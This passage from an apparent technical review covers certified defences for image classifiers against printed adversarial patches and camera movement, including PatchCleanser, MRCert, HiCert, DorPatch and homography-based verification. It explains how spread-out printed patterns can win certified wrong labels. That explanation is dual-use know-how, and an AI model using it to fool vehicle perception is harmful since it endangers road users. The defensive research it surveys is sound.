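A proper test would extend the tripod measurement proposed for the blur margin, which averages repeated frames with and without the print to find the pixels the print changes. The experimenter would add frames with a plain sheet of the same size, then check whether the smallest region containing the changed pixels fits inside a certified region. The experimenter should design the printed pattern against the complete defence, not just the model inside it, because otherwise a good result would be weak evidence that the defence works.

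The certification procedure would run on every clean frame, using the known correct label. Running it on frames that show the printed patch instead would be unreliable, because DorPatch, an attack on defences that mask parts of the image, can cause wrong labels to be certified.

The experimenter should also build a composite for each pair, taking the pixels inside the certified region from the printed frame and all other pixels from the clean frame. The composite differs from the clean frame only inside that region, so it belongs to A(x) whatever the camera did. If the clean frame has a certificate, the defended model's output on the composite must be correct. An incorrect output would point to a mistake in the proof or the software.

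If the model is instead right on the composite and wrong on the real printed frame, a difference outside the region must have changed the answer, because the two pictures are identical inside it. It could be blur, a shift in exposure or sensor noise. Repeated clean frames show how often noise alone changes the answer, and locking the exposure helps to separate the effects of blur and exposure.

For a moving camera, a motorised rail could repeat the same approach with and without the panel. Experimenters would need to record the distance, angle, light level and exposure setting for each view, so that the results show where each condition fails. The sample size should be the number of independent approaches or poses, not frames. With no failures in 59 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

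Reconstructed scenes like those in AdvScene could provide a clean counterpart for every rendered view, which is impossible when filming a real van from a passing car. Certifying all 2,457 clean views of one scene with PatchCleanser's 36 masks would take about 1.6 million classifications, which is feasible offline. This would estimate how certificates appear and disappear as the camera approaches an object. It would not certify the real frames, because the clean renderings differ from the photographs by about 0.14 per pixel value, or roughly 35 levels on a 0–255 scale if the reported values run from 0 to 1.

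The renderings can't replace photographs for measuring the changed pixels either. Yuan and Zhang's method penalises any change outside the patch while it attaches the pattern, so it suppresses the spread that the test is meant to measure. The background in their renderings still changes by about 0.05 on average when they add the patch. On the same assumption about scale, that is about 12 levels, several times the exposure shift calculated earlier for the white panel at 4 m.

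## Certificates issued on live camera frames

Before deployment, developers can run the certification procedure on labelled images they know are clean. On the road, the procedure receives a frame that may already contain a printed adversarial pattern, without the correct label or a clean version of the frame. A useful certificate for such a frame has to guarantee both that a patch could not change the answer and that a pattern already in the frame has not changed it.

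### Warnings instead of answers

PatchCleanser and MRCert provide certified recovery, in which the defence returns the right answer despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only a warning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *CrossCert* that existing recovery defences don't systematically give warnings, and that existing detection defences can't restore the right label.

A developer can build a detection defence from one round of masks. The defence compares the model's label for the unmasked frame with its labels for the masked frames, and warns if any masked label differs. Suppose the model labels the clean van correctly under every mask. If the panel then changes the label of the unmasked frame to "bus", the model still labels the frame "van" when a mask hides the panel, and the disagreement triggers the warning.

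This is easier for a clean image to pass than PatchCleanser's two-mask test, so more images qualify. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) certified both detection and recovery for models that label every pixel. On a collection of varied scenes, they certified detection for 63% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image, and recovery for 46% against a patch covering 0.5%.

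The absence of a warning doesn't certify the answer, though. The detection theorem of Yatsura and colleagues guarantees an unchanged answer only if the check passes on both the clean image and the attacked one, and the car can only check the frame it has. If the model mistakes the clean van for a caravan behind one of the masks, the guarantee doesn't apply. An attacker can then place the panel where that mask hides it and look for a pattern that makes the model answer "caravan" on the unmasked frame and behind every other mask. If such a pattern exists, all the labels agree and the wrong answer passes without a warning.

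HiCert, the method in the December 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, extends detection to some of these images by using the model's confidence, a score between 0 and 1 for each label. It warns if a masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one, or if the confidence on any masked image is below a threshold such as 0.8. The guarantee can therefore cover a clean image even if some masks lead to wrong labels, as long as those labels all have low confidence. When a mask hides the panel, the model gives either the right label or a wrong one with low confidence, and HiCert warns in both cases.

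On ImageNet with 32-pixel square patches, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 69.3% to 82.0%, close to the model's clean accuracy of 82.5%. But the share of correctly labelled clean pictures that triggered a warning rose from 16.0% to 48.6%. If the rate were the same on road frames, a car that slowed down at every warning would slow down for about half the scenes it recognised correctly. Certified accuracy for detection means little without the false-alarm rate, because with a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every picture by warning about every picture.

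CrossCert limits an attacker's ability to cause warnings. It compares two recovery defences and certifies that some images will get the right label without a warning, whatever the patch. Up to 44.68% of ImageNet images received this certificate.

### Why an altered frame loses its certificate

PatchCleanser's test compares every label with the true one. To run it on a live frame, a developer can replace the true label with the model's label for the unmasked frame. The procedure then issues a certificate if the model gives that label to every copy of the frame with two masks.

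Zhou and colleagues prove in the MRCert paper that this fails whenever a patch has changed the model's answer on a certified image. For example, the model may label the unmasked frame "bus". The mask that hides the panel produces the same picture from this frame as from the clean one, and the model labels that picture "van" because the clean frame was certified. The labels disagree, so the frame gets no certificate. PatchCleanser still returns "van", but the car's software cannot confirm that this answer is guaranteed.

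Dropping the comparison with the unmasked answer would help only against patterns that stop working when a mask covers any part of the picture, even a part far from the panel. Preparing for more patches doesn't solve the problem either, because the test still requires the same answer for all pictures, whether the panel is visible or hidden.

### How MRCert separates clean, once-patched and twice-patched frames

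Let y be the live frame with one panel in it and x its clean counterpart. A certificate at y covers x, but it also has to cover every other image in A(y), including frames that contain the panel and a second patch elsewhere. MRCert therefore needs a rule for twice-patched frames even when it assumes that attackers use only one patch. It applies three tests in order:

1. If every picture with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked frame, MRCert treats the frame as clean, or as harmlessly patched, and returns that label.
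2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label survives every choice of two further masks. If it finds one, it treats the frame as once-patched and returns that label.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a pair of masks whose shared label survives every choice of two further masks. If it finds one, it treats the frame as twice-patched and returns that label.

If all three tests fail, MRCert returns the label predicted for the unmasked frame. The second test adds two more masks because a frame with two patches could otherwise pass it with the wrong label. For example, if the chosen mask misses both patches and the model predicts "bus", the two extra masks can cover the patches and change the prediction back to the correct label, "van".

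MRCert uses one more mask to certify a frame than to test it. To certify a frame that passes the first test, every copy of it with three masks must get the same label as the unmasked frame. For a once-patched frame, at least one mask must give a label that stays the same when three more masks are added. MRCert never certifies twice-patched frames.

The proof for the once-patched frame resembles PatchCleanser's. Let c be the mask whose label, "van", stays the same when any three other masks are added. Suppose a second patch is placed anywhere on y, and let b be a mask that hides it. Any picture with both c and b gets the label "van", even with two more masks. Each of the three tests includes such pictures, so no other label can pass. If the first two tests fail, the pair c and b passes the third. If c already hides the second patch, c passes the second test by itself. MRCert therefore returns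 "van" for every image in A(y), including x.

### What the extra masks cost

If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, every patched version of it will receive a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified. A developer can measure the share of these images before deployment. That share is a lower bound on how often live certificates will be available under attack.

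They also attacked 500 ImageNet images and kept the most damaging patched version found for each. Adversarial certified accuracy is the share of versions misclassified by the undefended model that the defence both labels correctly and certifies. The table gives results in per cent for MRCert and PatchCURE, which used the same underlying model.

| Defence, patch width | Clean: certified accuracy | Clean: round-trip certified | Attacked: right label | Attacked: adversarial certified accuracy |
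|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 57.8 | 38.7 | 62.4 | 35.1 |
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 63.5 | impossible | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 39.5 | 15.6 | 49.0 | 24.8 |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 53.4 | impossible | 62.2 | 0.0 |

The 35.1% is about 150 of the 427 pictures on which the 16-pixel attack fooled the model. It is lower than the round-trip figure because it leaves out the pictures on which the attack failed. Over all 500 attacked pictures, MRCert certified 44.2% with the right label. The attack was thorough, with 80 random starts per picture, but it targeted the undefended model. An attacker who designed the pattern against MRCert might bring the result closer to the round-trip bound.

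PatchCURE returned the right label more often than MRCert at both sizes. MRCert's advantage is that it can identify some of the frames on which its answer is guaranteed, assuming each contains at most one patch of the stated size.

Voting defences can also certify altered frames. They classify many narrow strips of the picture and return the most common label. If a patch can touch at most Δ strips, it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2Δ votes. A patch already in the frame may have cut the lead by 2Δ, so the clean picture needs a lead of more than 4Δ. With strips 19 pixels wide starting at each of 224 columns, a 32-pixel patch touches up to 50 strips, so the right label must lead by more than 200 votes on the clean picture. In the MRCert experiments, a voting defence reached round-trip certified accuracy of 30.5% and 12.1% for the two patch sizes. Its clean accuracy was 71.4%, about 10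 points below MRCert's. Zhou and colleagues note that lower clean accuracy also means more certificates can protect wrong labels.

The van would rarely be round-trip certified. Even at 3.75 m, the shortest distance at which the panel fits the region, four of the 64-pixel masks PatchCleanser uses for 32-pixel squares can hide the van's whole rear except, at most, a cross two pixels wide. With 32-pixel masks, the van could be certified between 3.75 m and 5.6 m, but a defender would need tens of thousands of masks. MRCert's experiments used PatchCURE's masks, so the exact limits would differ.

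Slow certification is another obstacle. MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics card. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 34 m.

### When a print breaks the assumption

MRCert assumes that every incoming frame is either clean or patched inside one certified region. A printed pattern violates this assumption if it is too large, consists of separate pieces or changes pixels outside the region. The certificate for the received frame y still guarantees the same prediction for every image in A(y), the set of images that differ from y only within one certified region, but the clean frame x is no longer in that set.

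Some of the protection remains. Choose any certified region P and build an image u by copying the clean pixels into y inside P:

u = (1 − P) ⊙ y + P ⊙ x

The image u is in A(y), so a certificate at y guarantees that the defended model gives u and y the same answer. The remaining risk comes from whatever the print changed outside P, which is the only difference between u and x.

If the panel casts a faint blur past the region or makes the camera dim the frame by 4%, then u is the clean scene x with a faint halo or slightly lower brightness. The model will probably give the same answer on u as on x, though this isn't proven. If the panel is 40 pixels wide and the region is 32, u contains a strip of the attacker's pattern up to 8 pixels wide along one or two sides. If there are two panels at opposite corners of the door, u may contain one of them whole. The certificate then only establishes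 that the answer doesn't depend on the other panel, so it can be issued for "bus" as easily as for "van".

### Certified wrong answers

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this. In its attack, the pattern need not stay inside one bounded area. The attacker knows the model but nothing about the defence.

In digital tests on ImageNet, the pattern covered 3% to 12% of the pixels, and PatchCleanser used masks of three sizes. It issued a certificate when all the masked versions of a picture received the same label, without using the true label. Between 38.1% and 87.1% of the attacked pictures received both a wrong label and a certificate.

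Three older attacks that keep the pattern in one area never produced a certified wrong answer, even when the pattern covered 12% of the picture and the masks only 3%. Nobody had designed those patterns to withstand masking, so the result doesn't show that patches larger than the masks are harmless. An older attack using several separate stickers produced certified wrong answers in at most 5.5% of cases, so spreading a pattern out is not enough to defeat PatchCleanser reliably.

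For the physical test, He and colleagues printed two photographs of street signs, stuck the printed pattern on them and filmed them with a phone. They varied the lighting and filmed from 0.4 and 0.7 m at angles of up to 30 degrees. On 1,000 frames, PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4% with every mask size, compared with 100% without the pattern. The pattern therefore still caused wrong answers after being printed and filmed, but the paper doesn't report what share of the filmed frames was certified, so the test doesn't establish how often wrong answers receive certificates.

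PatchCleanser's theorem still holds for attacked camera frames. If the masked versions of an attacked frame are all classified as "bus", then no change inside one region can alter that answer. This guarantee does not cover the clean frame, because the attacker changed pixels in more than one region.

An operator cannot tell the two cases apart, because both produce a label with a certificate from the same checks on the pixels of one frame, and those checks do not show whether the assumption holds. A certificate also does not make it more likely that the frame is clean. When the pattern and the masks were the same size, attacked pictures received certified wrong labels about as often as PatchCleanser certifies clean pictures, and in most cases more often.

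Allowing for two separate patches helped little. PatchCleanser's accuracy under the digital attack rose by at most 6.1 percentage points, to 16.3%. This version used only one round of masking because the full procedure was too slow. MRCert's experiments used only single-square patches. A spread-out pattern would have to withstand three masks instead of two to get a certificate by MRCert's first route, which is harder, but no proof rules it out.

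He and colleagues suggest keeping the model secret to weaken the attack, since only 45.3% of patterns designed for one network also fooled a different one. They also suggest using a separate text reader to check the classifier's answer on signs with words, though this check could fail if the attacker designs the pattern to fool both.

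## Certificates for a moved camera: from rotation smoothing to verified homographies

A patch certificate concerns one frame, and the next frame, taken from a slightly different position, needs a certificate of its own. Geometric certificates deal with the movement itself. Write φ(x, α) for the picture x after a movement α, such as a rotation by α degrees or a camera shift of α centimetres. A geometric certificate for a classifier g is a proof that

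g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in a stated range.

The attacker, or a pothole, chooses α and nothing else. None of the experiments described below includes an adversarial patch.

A single number, α, can describe the camera's movement, but the movement changes almost every pixel. If the camera behind the van turns by one degree, the middle of the picture shifts by about 17 pixels, and a pixel that showed white paint may now show a black tyre. As with exposure, a separate bound on each pixel would allow far more changes than the camera produces, so geometric certificates use the fact that all the pixels depend on the same α.

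### Why interpolation gets in the way

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to the pixels, but a defender can randomize the transformation instead. To protect a classifier against brightness changes, the defender brightens or darkens the picture by many random amounts, drawn from a bell curve, and returns the most common label. If an attacker has already brightened the picture, the two changes add up as long as no pixel reaches pure white, so the attack only shifts the bell curve. If it shifts the curve by one standard deviation, a label that had 95% of the vote keeps at least 74%.

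*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always gives the same result as applying it once with some other setting. Gaussian blur is one example. Rotation is not resolvable because the rotated pixel grid doesn't line up with the original, so software has to interpolate, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest old ones.

If a row of three pixels with values 0, 1, 0 is shifted right by half a pixel, the bright pixel becomes two pixels of 0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas one whole-pixel shift gives a single pixel of value 1. The two half-shifts blur the row in a way that no single shift can reproduce. Similarly, an attacker's rotation followed by a defender's random rotation is not equivalent to a single rotation, so the argument with the shifted bell curve no longer applies.

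Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, handled this obstacle by bounding the interpolation error. They offer three guarantees of different strength, which they call heuristic, distributional and individual. For the individual guarantee, they either bound the error statistically or work backwards from the received image to the images that could have produced it.

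TSS instead samples many angles across the range and calculates how much the picture can change between neighboring samples, using a limit on how fast the pixels vary. If the classifier tolerates that much change at every sampled angle, the label stays the same at all the angles in between. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of pictures for every rotation within 30 degrees in either direction. They describe TSS as the first method with a nontrivial result of this kind on ImageNet. DeformRS, which Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues published in 2021, reports 39% for rotations within 10 degrees. Its range is a third as wide, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

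Rotating a picture about its centre has the same effect as rolling the camera about its viewing direction, but it can't reproduce the change in perspective when a camera turns to the side or moves past an object.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, removed the interpolation problem by starting from a 3D model, a dense cloud of coloured points, instead of a photograph. To make a picture for any camera position, they project every point onto the pixel grid and keep the nearest point at each pixel. Camera movement is then resolvable, because each picture comes from the point cloud and not from another picture. For example, moving the camera 3 cm and then 2 cm along a line gives exactly the same picture as moving it 5 cm.

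The smoothed classifier classifies pictures from many random camera positions and returns the most common label. For movement along one axis, the certificate holds for shifts smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the spread of the random positions, Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of the winning label and p₂ an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. With a spread of 10 cm, a certificate for shifts of up to 10 cm needs a winning label with just over 84% of the vote if one other label takes all the rest.

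The test scene was a simulated room, 3 m by 3 m, with one of 20 objects on a table. The best models certified 81.7% of the test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object, 88.3% for rolls of up to 7 degrees, and 96.7% for turns to the side of up to 2.5 degrees. These percentages are high partly because the task is easy, with only 20 labels and an otherwise empty room.

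The method requires a point cloud containing everything the camera could see from any of the random positions. A car approaching an unfamiliar van has no such point cloud. The smoothed classifier also needs pictures from all those positions for each prediction, and a car can't move its camera to a thousand positions for every frame.

Hu and colleagues tried a version that needed less computation on a real robot arm with a camera on its hand, using six objects and 114 test positions. They smoothed over ten samples and checked ten movements in each range, up to 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees, but issued no certificates. Smoothing raised the share of pictures classified correctly under all ten movements by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis.

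*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again adds random noise to the pixels instead of to the camera's motion. The method divides the range of movement into steps so small that, within a step, every pixel keeps the value it has at one end or the other. The noise gives a guarantee at each end, and if that guarantee covers the difference between the two ends, the label holds throughout the step. For movements of up to 10 mm, this takes about 3,500 rendered pictures instead of 10,000, and the defender can render them in advance.

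The certified accuracy of about 80% in the 2023 paper's abstract is relative to that of the older method, camera motion smoothing. For movements of up to 10 mm, the new method certified 39.2% of pictures and camera motion smoothing certified 49.1%. Camera motion smoothing did far better in its own paper, over a range ten times as wide. It probably did worse in the 2023 comparison because both methods used the same base networks, which the researchers had trained to cope with pixel noise.

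Another variant certified 40.0%. It needs depth measurements from only one viewpoint, which a stereo or depth camera can supply, but it assumes that no surface hidden from that viewpoint comes into view in front of the surfaces already measured. A cyclist emerging from behind the van would violate this assumption.

### Statistical and deterministic guarantees

Smoothing estimates the vote from a sample, so its certificates can be wrong. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used 99% confidence, which allows up to a 1% chance of a false certificate per picture. Over the 150 frames of a five-second approach, that allows up to 1.5 false certificates on average. In *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), Hu, Liu and Zhao argue that such errors make statistical guarantees unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

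More samples reduce the error rate, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. If 1,000 samples all agree, the lower bound on the winning share is 99.54% at 99% confidence. If 10,000 agree, a defender could demand 99.99% confidence and still get a bound of 99.91%. The bigger difference is that a deterministic method certifies an ordinary network that classifies each frame once, while smoothing certifies a vote over many altered pictures. The car would have to run that vote on every frame.

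Deterministic methods for flat pictures already existed, and *GSmooth* (2022), which presents a smoothing method, includes several as baselines. VeriVis tries every possible outcome, which works when the transformation has a finite number of settings. DeepG encloses the outcomes between linear bounds.

Hu, Liu and Zhao extended the deterministic approach to a moving camera, again with a dense point cloud. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark for such verification, based on the same simulated room, with ranges such as 0.01 mm of travel and 0.00025 degrees of rotation on pictures of 56 by 32 pixels. The 10 cm range in the first smoothing paper is 10,000 times as wide as the 0.01 mm range.

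### From the camera's pose to a matrix

Durand and colleagues do without the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat. Two views of a flat surface differ by a homography, and they calculate its matrix directly from the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the centre of the picture. R describes how the camera rotates and t how it shifts. The surface faces direction n and lies at distance d from the first camera position. From right to left, K⁻¹ turns a pixel into a direction in space, the bracket converts that direction to the second camera's point of view, and K turns the result back into a pixel.

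The shift appears only in the ratio t/d, so a 10 cm movement matters ten times as much for a surface 1 m away as for one 10 m away. If the camera rotates without shifting, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so the matrix is correct for a scene of any shape.

### The path of one pixel

To build the picture from the moved camera, the software takes each pixel of the new picture and finds where its content was in the old one. Suppose the camera turns to the side by an angle ψ. For a pixel in column u, with the picture's centre at column c and focal length f, the content comes from column

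u₀ = c + f tan(β + ψ), where tan β = (u − c)/f.

This is a shorter form of the paper's equation. The angle β is the pixel's direction from the middle of the view, and turning the camera adds ψ to it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the central pixel takes its content from 17 pixels away after a turn of 1 degree, 87 pixels after 5 degrees and 176 pixels after 10 degrees. The row also changes slightly for pixels above or below the centre.

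As ψ grows, the source position moves across the original image, and the new pixel's value changes with the pixels that position crosses. In one traffic-sign example, Durand and colleagues follow a single pixel through a 10-degree turn as it goes from black to white to grey. The source position rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the value is an average of the four nearest ones, with more weight on the closest. Durand and colleagues therefore have to include interpolation in the curve they bound, but it no longer blocks the proof, because they don't need to combine two movements into one.

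### Lines that the curve cannot cross

A network verifier can handle straight lines but can't handle such a curve directly, so Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel's curve between two line segments below and two above. They adapted the procedure from work by Batten and colleagues on rotations of flat pictures.

They first calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles and fit the lines as closely as possible. This isn't yet a proof, because the curve may cross a line between two samples. To rule that out, they need a limit on how fast the curve can change, called a Lipschitz constant. They calculate it by multiplying the speed at which the source position moves by the steepest change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, then adding the slope of the line.

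Suppose the lower line lies above the curve by 0.01 at both 1.0 and 1.2 degrees, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the gap can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, then between those angles it is at most

0.01 + (0.2 × 0.2)/2 = 0.03.

The main tests used a tolerance of 0.01. The bound of 0.03 exceeds the measured gap by more than that, so the procedure splits the interval and calculates the gap at 1.1 degrees. If the gap there is also 0.01, the bound for each half is 0.02 and the splitting stops. Lowering the line by 0.02 then puts it below the curve at every angle in the interval. The same steps raise the upper line, and the software repeats the procedure for every pixel.

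The rate limit would fail at an angle where the homography's denominator reaches zero. For the pictures in the paper, that happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the tested ranges. A mistake in the limit would be more serious, since every certificate depends on it. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left out the slope of the line and a term in the interpolation formula.

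### What the verifier does

The lines go to VENUS, a program that checks whether any input within given limits can change a network's answer. Each unit in these networks outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so once the program fixes which units are at zero, the rest of the calculation is linear. VENUS searches through the possible combinations of units at zero for an angle and a set of pixel values between the lines that would give a wrong label. If it proves that there are none, the picture is certified.

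Durand and colleagues had to modify VENUS because it was designed to take a fixed interval for each pixel. Fixed intervals allow one pixel to take its value from a 0-degree turn while its neighbour takes its value from a 5-degree turn. The sloping lines prevent much of this mixing because all the pixels must lie within their limits for the same angle.

### Digits, photographs and traffic signs

The main tests used networks from the VNN competition and 100 pictures from each of three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the network's answer is correct and provably stays the same over the whole range, with each movement tested separately.

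| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning to the side) | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement gave the best results on digits and photographs. Under the paper's assumptions, these movements only rotate or slant the picture, and networks often train on pictures altered this way. Pitch and yaw change the perspective, and far fewer pictures kept a guaranteed label under them.

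The certified share drops sharply as the range of angles widens. For yaw on handwritten digits, it fell from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10 degrees. Larger digit networks did worse, with 15% and 7% at 5 degrees. All these ranges start at zero, so they cover a turn to one side only.

The degrees and metres also correspond less closely to real camera movements than they appear to. MNIST images don't come from a calibrated camera, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that made the angles reasonable. For the shifts, they used a forward-facing camera above flat ground, so moving the camera sideways slants the picture. A traffic sign or a van door faces the camera, and the same matrix then gives a plain shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways would shift the whole door by 25 pixels at a distance of 4 m. The GTSRB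 rows for shifts are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a car drives past a sign.

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. It classified about 91% of its test pictures correctly, and they selected pictures for verification from that group. They certified 16% of the selected pictures for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. They shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels to keep the calculation manageable. The training data included rotated, shifted and distorted pictures, but they did not use any method designed to make the network certifiable.

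### When no certificate is not a failure

An uncertified picture has not necessarily fooled the network, because the verifier may have run out of time. This happened 178 times for the traffic signs, or in about 30% of cases if each of the six movements was tried on all 100 pictures. For yaw on a larger CIFAR-10 network, VENUS certified 6% of the pictures and timed out on 50%, so with unlimited time it could have certified anywhere from 6% to 56%.

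Even when VENUS finishes its search and finds a wrong label, the failure may not be real. The lines limit each pixel separately, so the space between them includes pictures that no camera pose produces, and the wrong label may belong to one of these. To demonstrate a real failure, a researcher would have to take the angle from the result, generate the true picture at that angle and run the network on it.

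The tolerance of 0.01 makes this problem worse. The procedure, as the paper describes it, moves each line by at least that amount, so even at an angle of zero every pixel can vary independently by about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels in either direction. If changes of that size can make a network give a wrong label, this method can't certify it for even the smallest movement. Durand and colleagues note that the traffic-sign networks are known to be fragile under simple pixel changes, so the zeros in the last column may reflect that fragility more than the effect of camera movement.

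The same doubt applies to the runway result. From 100 m above flat ground, a 10 cm shift moves the content of a 32-pixel picture by less than a fiftieth of a pixel, assuming a 60-degree field of view. The true pictures hardly differ, so if that test used the same tolerance, loose bounds could explain many of the missing certificates. A smaller tolerance would settle this but take longer to compute.

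Splitting the range can also help, because each curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range and the bounds fit better. If a verifier separately certifies yaw from 0 to 1 degree, from 1 to 2, and so on up to 5, the picture is certified for the whole 5 degrees. Splitting can't certify a picture if the network's prediction changes within the range.

Both remedies add to an already long calculation. On a laptop, bounding the pixels took 42 seconds on average for a digit and 31 minutes for a CIFAR-10 photograph. For a traffic sign, the verification step took about 89 minutes. This is too slow for live frames in a car, but an engineer could run the calculation in advance on a set of reference pictures.

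### The flat scene

When the camera changes position, the proof assumes that everything in the picture lies in one plane. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, the van's door at 4 m shifts by 25 pixels in the image, but a building at 40 m shifts by only 2.5. The homography for the door would shift both by 25 pixels, so the real frame isn't among the pictures the certificate covers. The assumption is much closer to true for a tight crop of a road sign or a camera pointed at road markings. It isn't needed when the camera only rotates on the spot.

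Durand and colleagues also assume that the lens distortion is known, so that software can straighten the picture first, and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. A lamp post in front of a sign would cover a different part of the sign from each camera position. The homography also leaves every colour unchanged, but glare on a glossy sign changes with the viewing angle.

Even a pure rotation brings new scenery into the frame. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-degree turn exposes a new strip about 105 pixels wide. The main tests fill such gaps with black. On CIFAR-10, for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, filling them with a mirror image of the nearby content raised the certified share from 34% to 42%, but it made no difference for the traffic signs. Neither method shows the real scenery, which a 3D model would need to include.

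Finally, the operator has to know that the camera stayed within the certified range. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites recent work by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff that calculates guaranteed bounds on a camera's pose from its images. If those bounds fit inside the certified range, the operator can apply the certificate without relying on a single pose estimate.

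## Joining a patch certificate to a viewpoint certificate

As a car approaches the van, its classifier must handle the printed panel and the car's own movement at the same time. Suppose the classifier has a patch certificate for the frontal frame and a geometric certificate showing that the clean frame keeps the label "van" when the camera turns by up to 5 degrees. The label can still change when the camera turns with the panel in view, just as a patch and small pixel changes can together change a label that neither would change alone.

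A patch certificate and a viewpoint certificate can both be correct and still not guarantee the label when the panel is present and the camera turns. For example, a classifier might divide the picture into five vertical strips, classify each one separately and return the label with the most votes. On the clean frontal frame, four strips give "van" and one gives "bus". The panel lies inside one strip, so it can flip at most one vote, and turning the camera also flips at most one. Either change alone leaves "van" ahead by at least three to two. If the panel flips one "van" strip and the turn flips another, "bus" wins by three to two.

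Adding up the lost votes would have revealed the danger, but a certificate that gives only a "yes" leaves out those numbers. If all five strips had given "van", the label would have survived the loss of two votes. Even so, the sum can be too low, because the turn also moves the panel. If the panel then straddles two strips, it can flip both, and the turn may flip a third. The limit on how many votes the panel can flip therefore has to hold at every view in the range.

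### What a joint certificate has to prove

Let φ(x, α) again be the clean frame after a camera movement α. A joint certificate for a classifier g is a proof that

g(z) = g(x) for every α in the range and every z in A_α(φ(x, α)).

The set A_α contains the attacked images from the original definition, with regions large enough to hold the print and its blur margin as they appear at α. The defender needs a patch certificate at every view.

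The joint certificate allows the attacker a different pattern at each view, although a printed sheet stays the same. This extra freedom doesn't make the defender's task harder, because if some pattern works at 3 degrees, the attacker can print it and wait for the camera to reach that angle. The difference would matter only for a system that combines several frames before it acts.

### Counting the crops that a patch can reach

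Voting defences are a good place to start because their proofs are based on how many votes a patch can affect. That number depends on the patch's size and shape but not on the image's content.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, built on a defence against attackers who change a few scattered pixels. That defence classified a picture many times, each time from a small random selection of its pixels. Since a patch is compact, Levine and Feizi used only one compact block of pixels each time, which is less likely to overlap the patch. In their example of a 3-by-3 patch on an 8-by-8 picture, a 2-by-2 block includes part of the patch 25% of the time, compared with 46% for four pixels chosen at random.

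Blocks also remove the need for sampling. On handwritten digits, the older defence kept 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10^73 selections, too many to classify. With one block for each starting pixel, the defender can classify every block and count the votes exactly, which is why the method is called derandomized smoothing.

If the blocks are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most (m + s − 1)² blocks. As with the strip votes described earlier, the answer is safe if the right label leads by more than

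2(m + s − 1)²

votes. For strips that run the full height of the picture, the same argument gives 2(m + s − 1). On CIFAR-10, the collection of 32-pixel photographs, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of pictures against a 5-pixel square, compared with 30.3% for the bound propagation of Chiang and colleagues. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against a 42-pixel square.

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, used a similar vote: their defence classifies random crops of the picture independently and returns the majority label. They report that it is particularly effective against patches that undergo affine transformations such as rotation and slanting, and that it has higher certified accuracy and faster inference than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A Bosch patent, *Systems and methods with robust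 classifiers that defend against patch attacks* (Lin, Norouzzadeh and colleagues, 2023), describes the same basic procedure.

### What a 45-degree turn costs

The effect of rotating a patch is easiest to calculate for a defence that uses every possible crop once. A 32 × 32 pixel image contains 23 × 23 = 529 crops of 10 × 10 pixels, and an upright 5 × 5 patch overlaps at most 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The right label must lead by more than 2 × 196 = 392 votes, so it needs at least 461 votes if all the others go to one rival.

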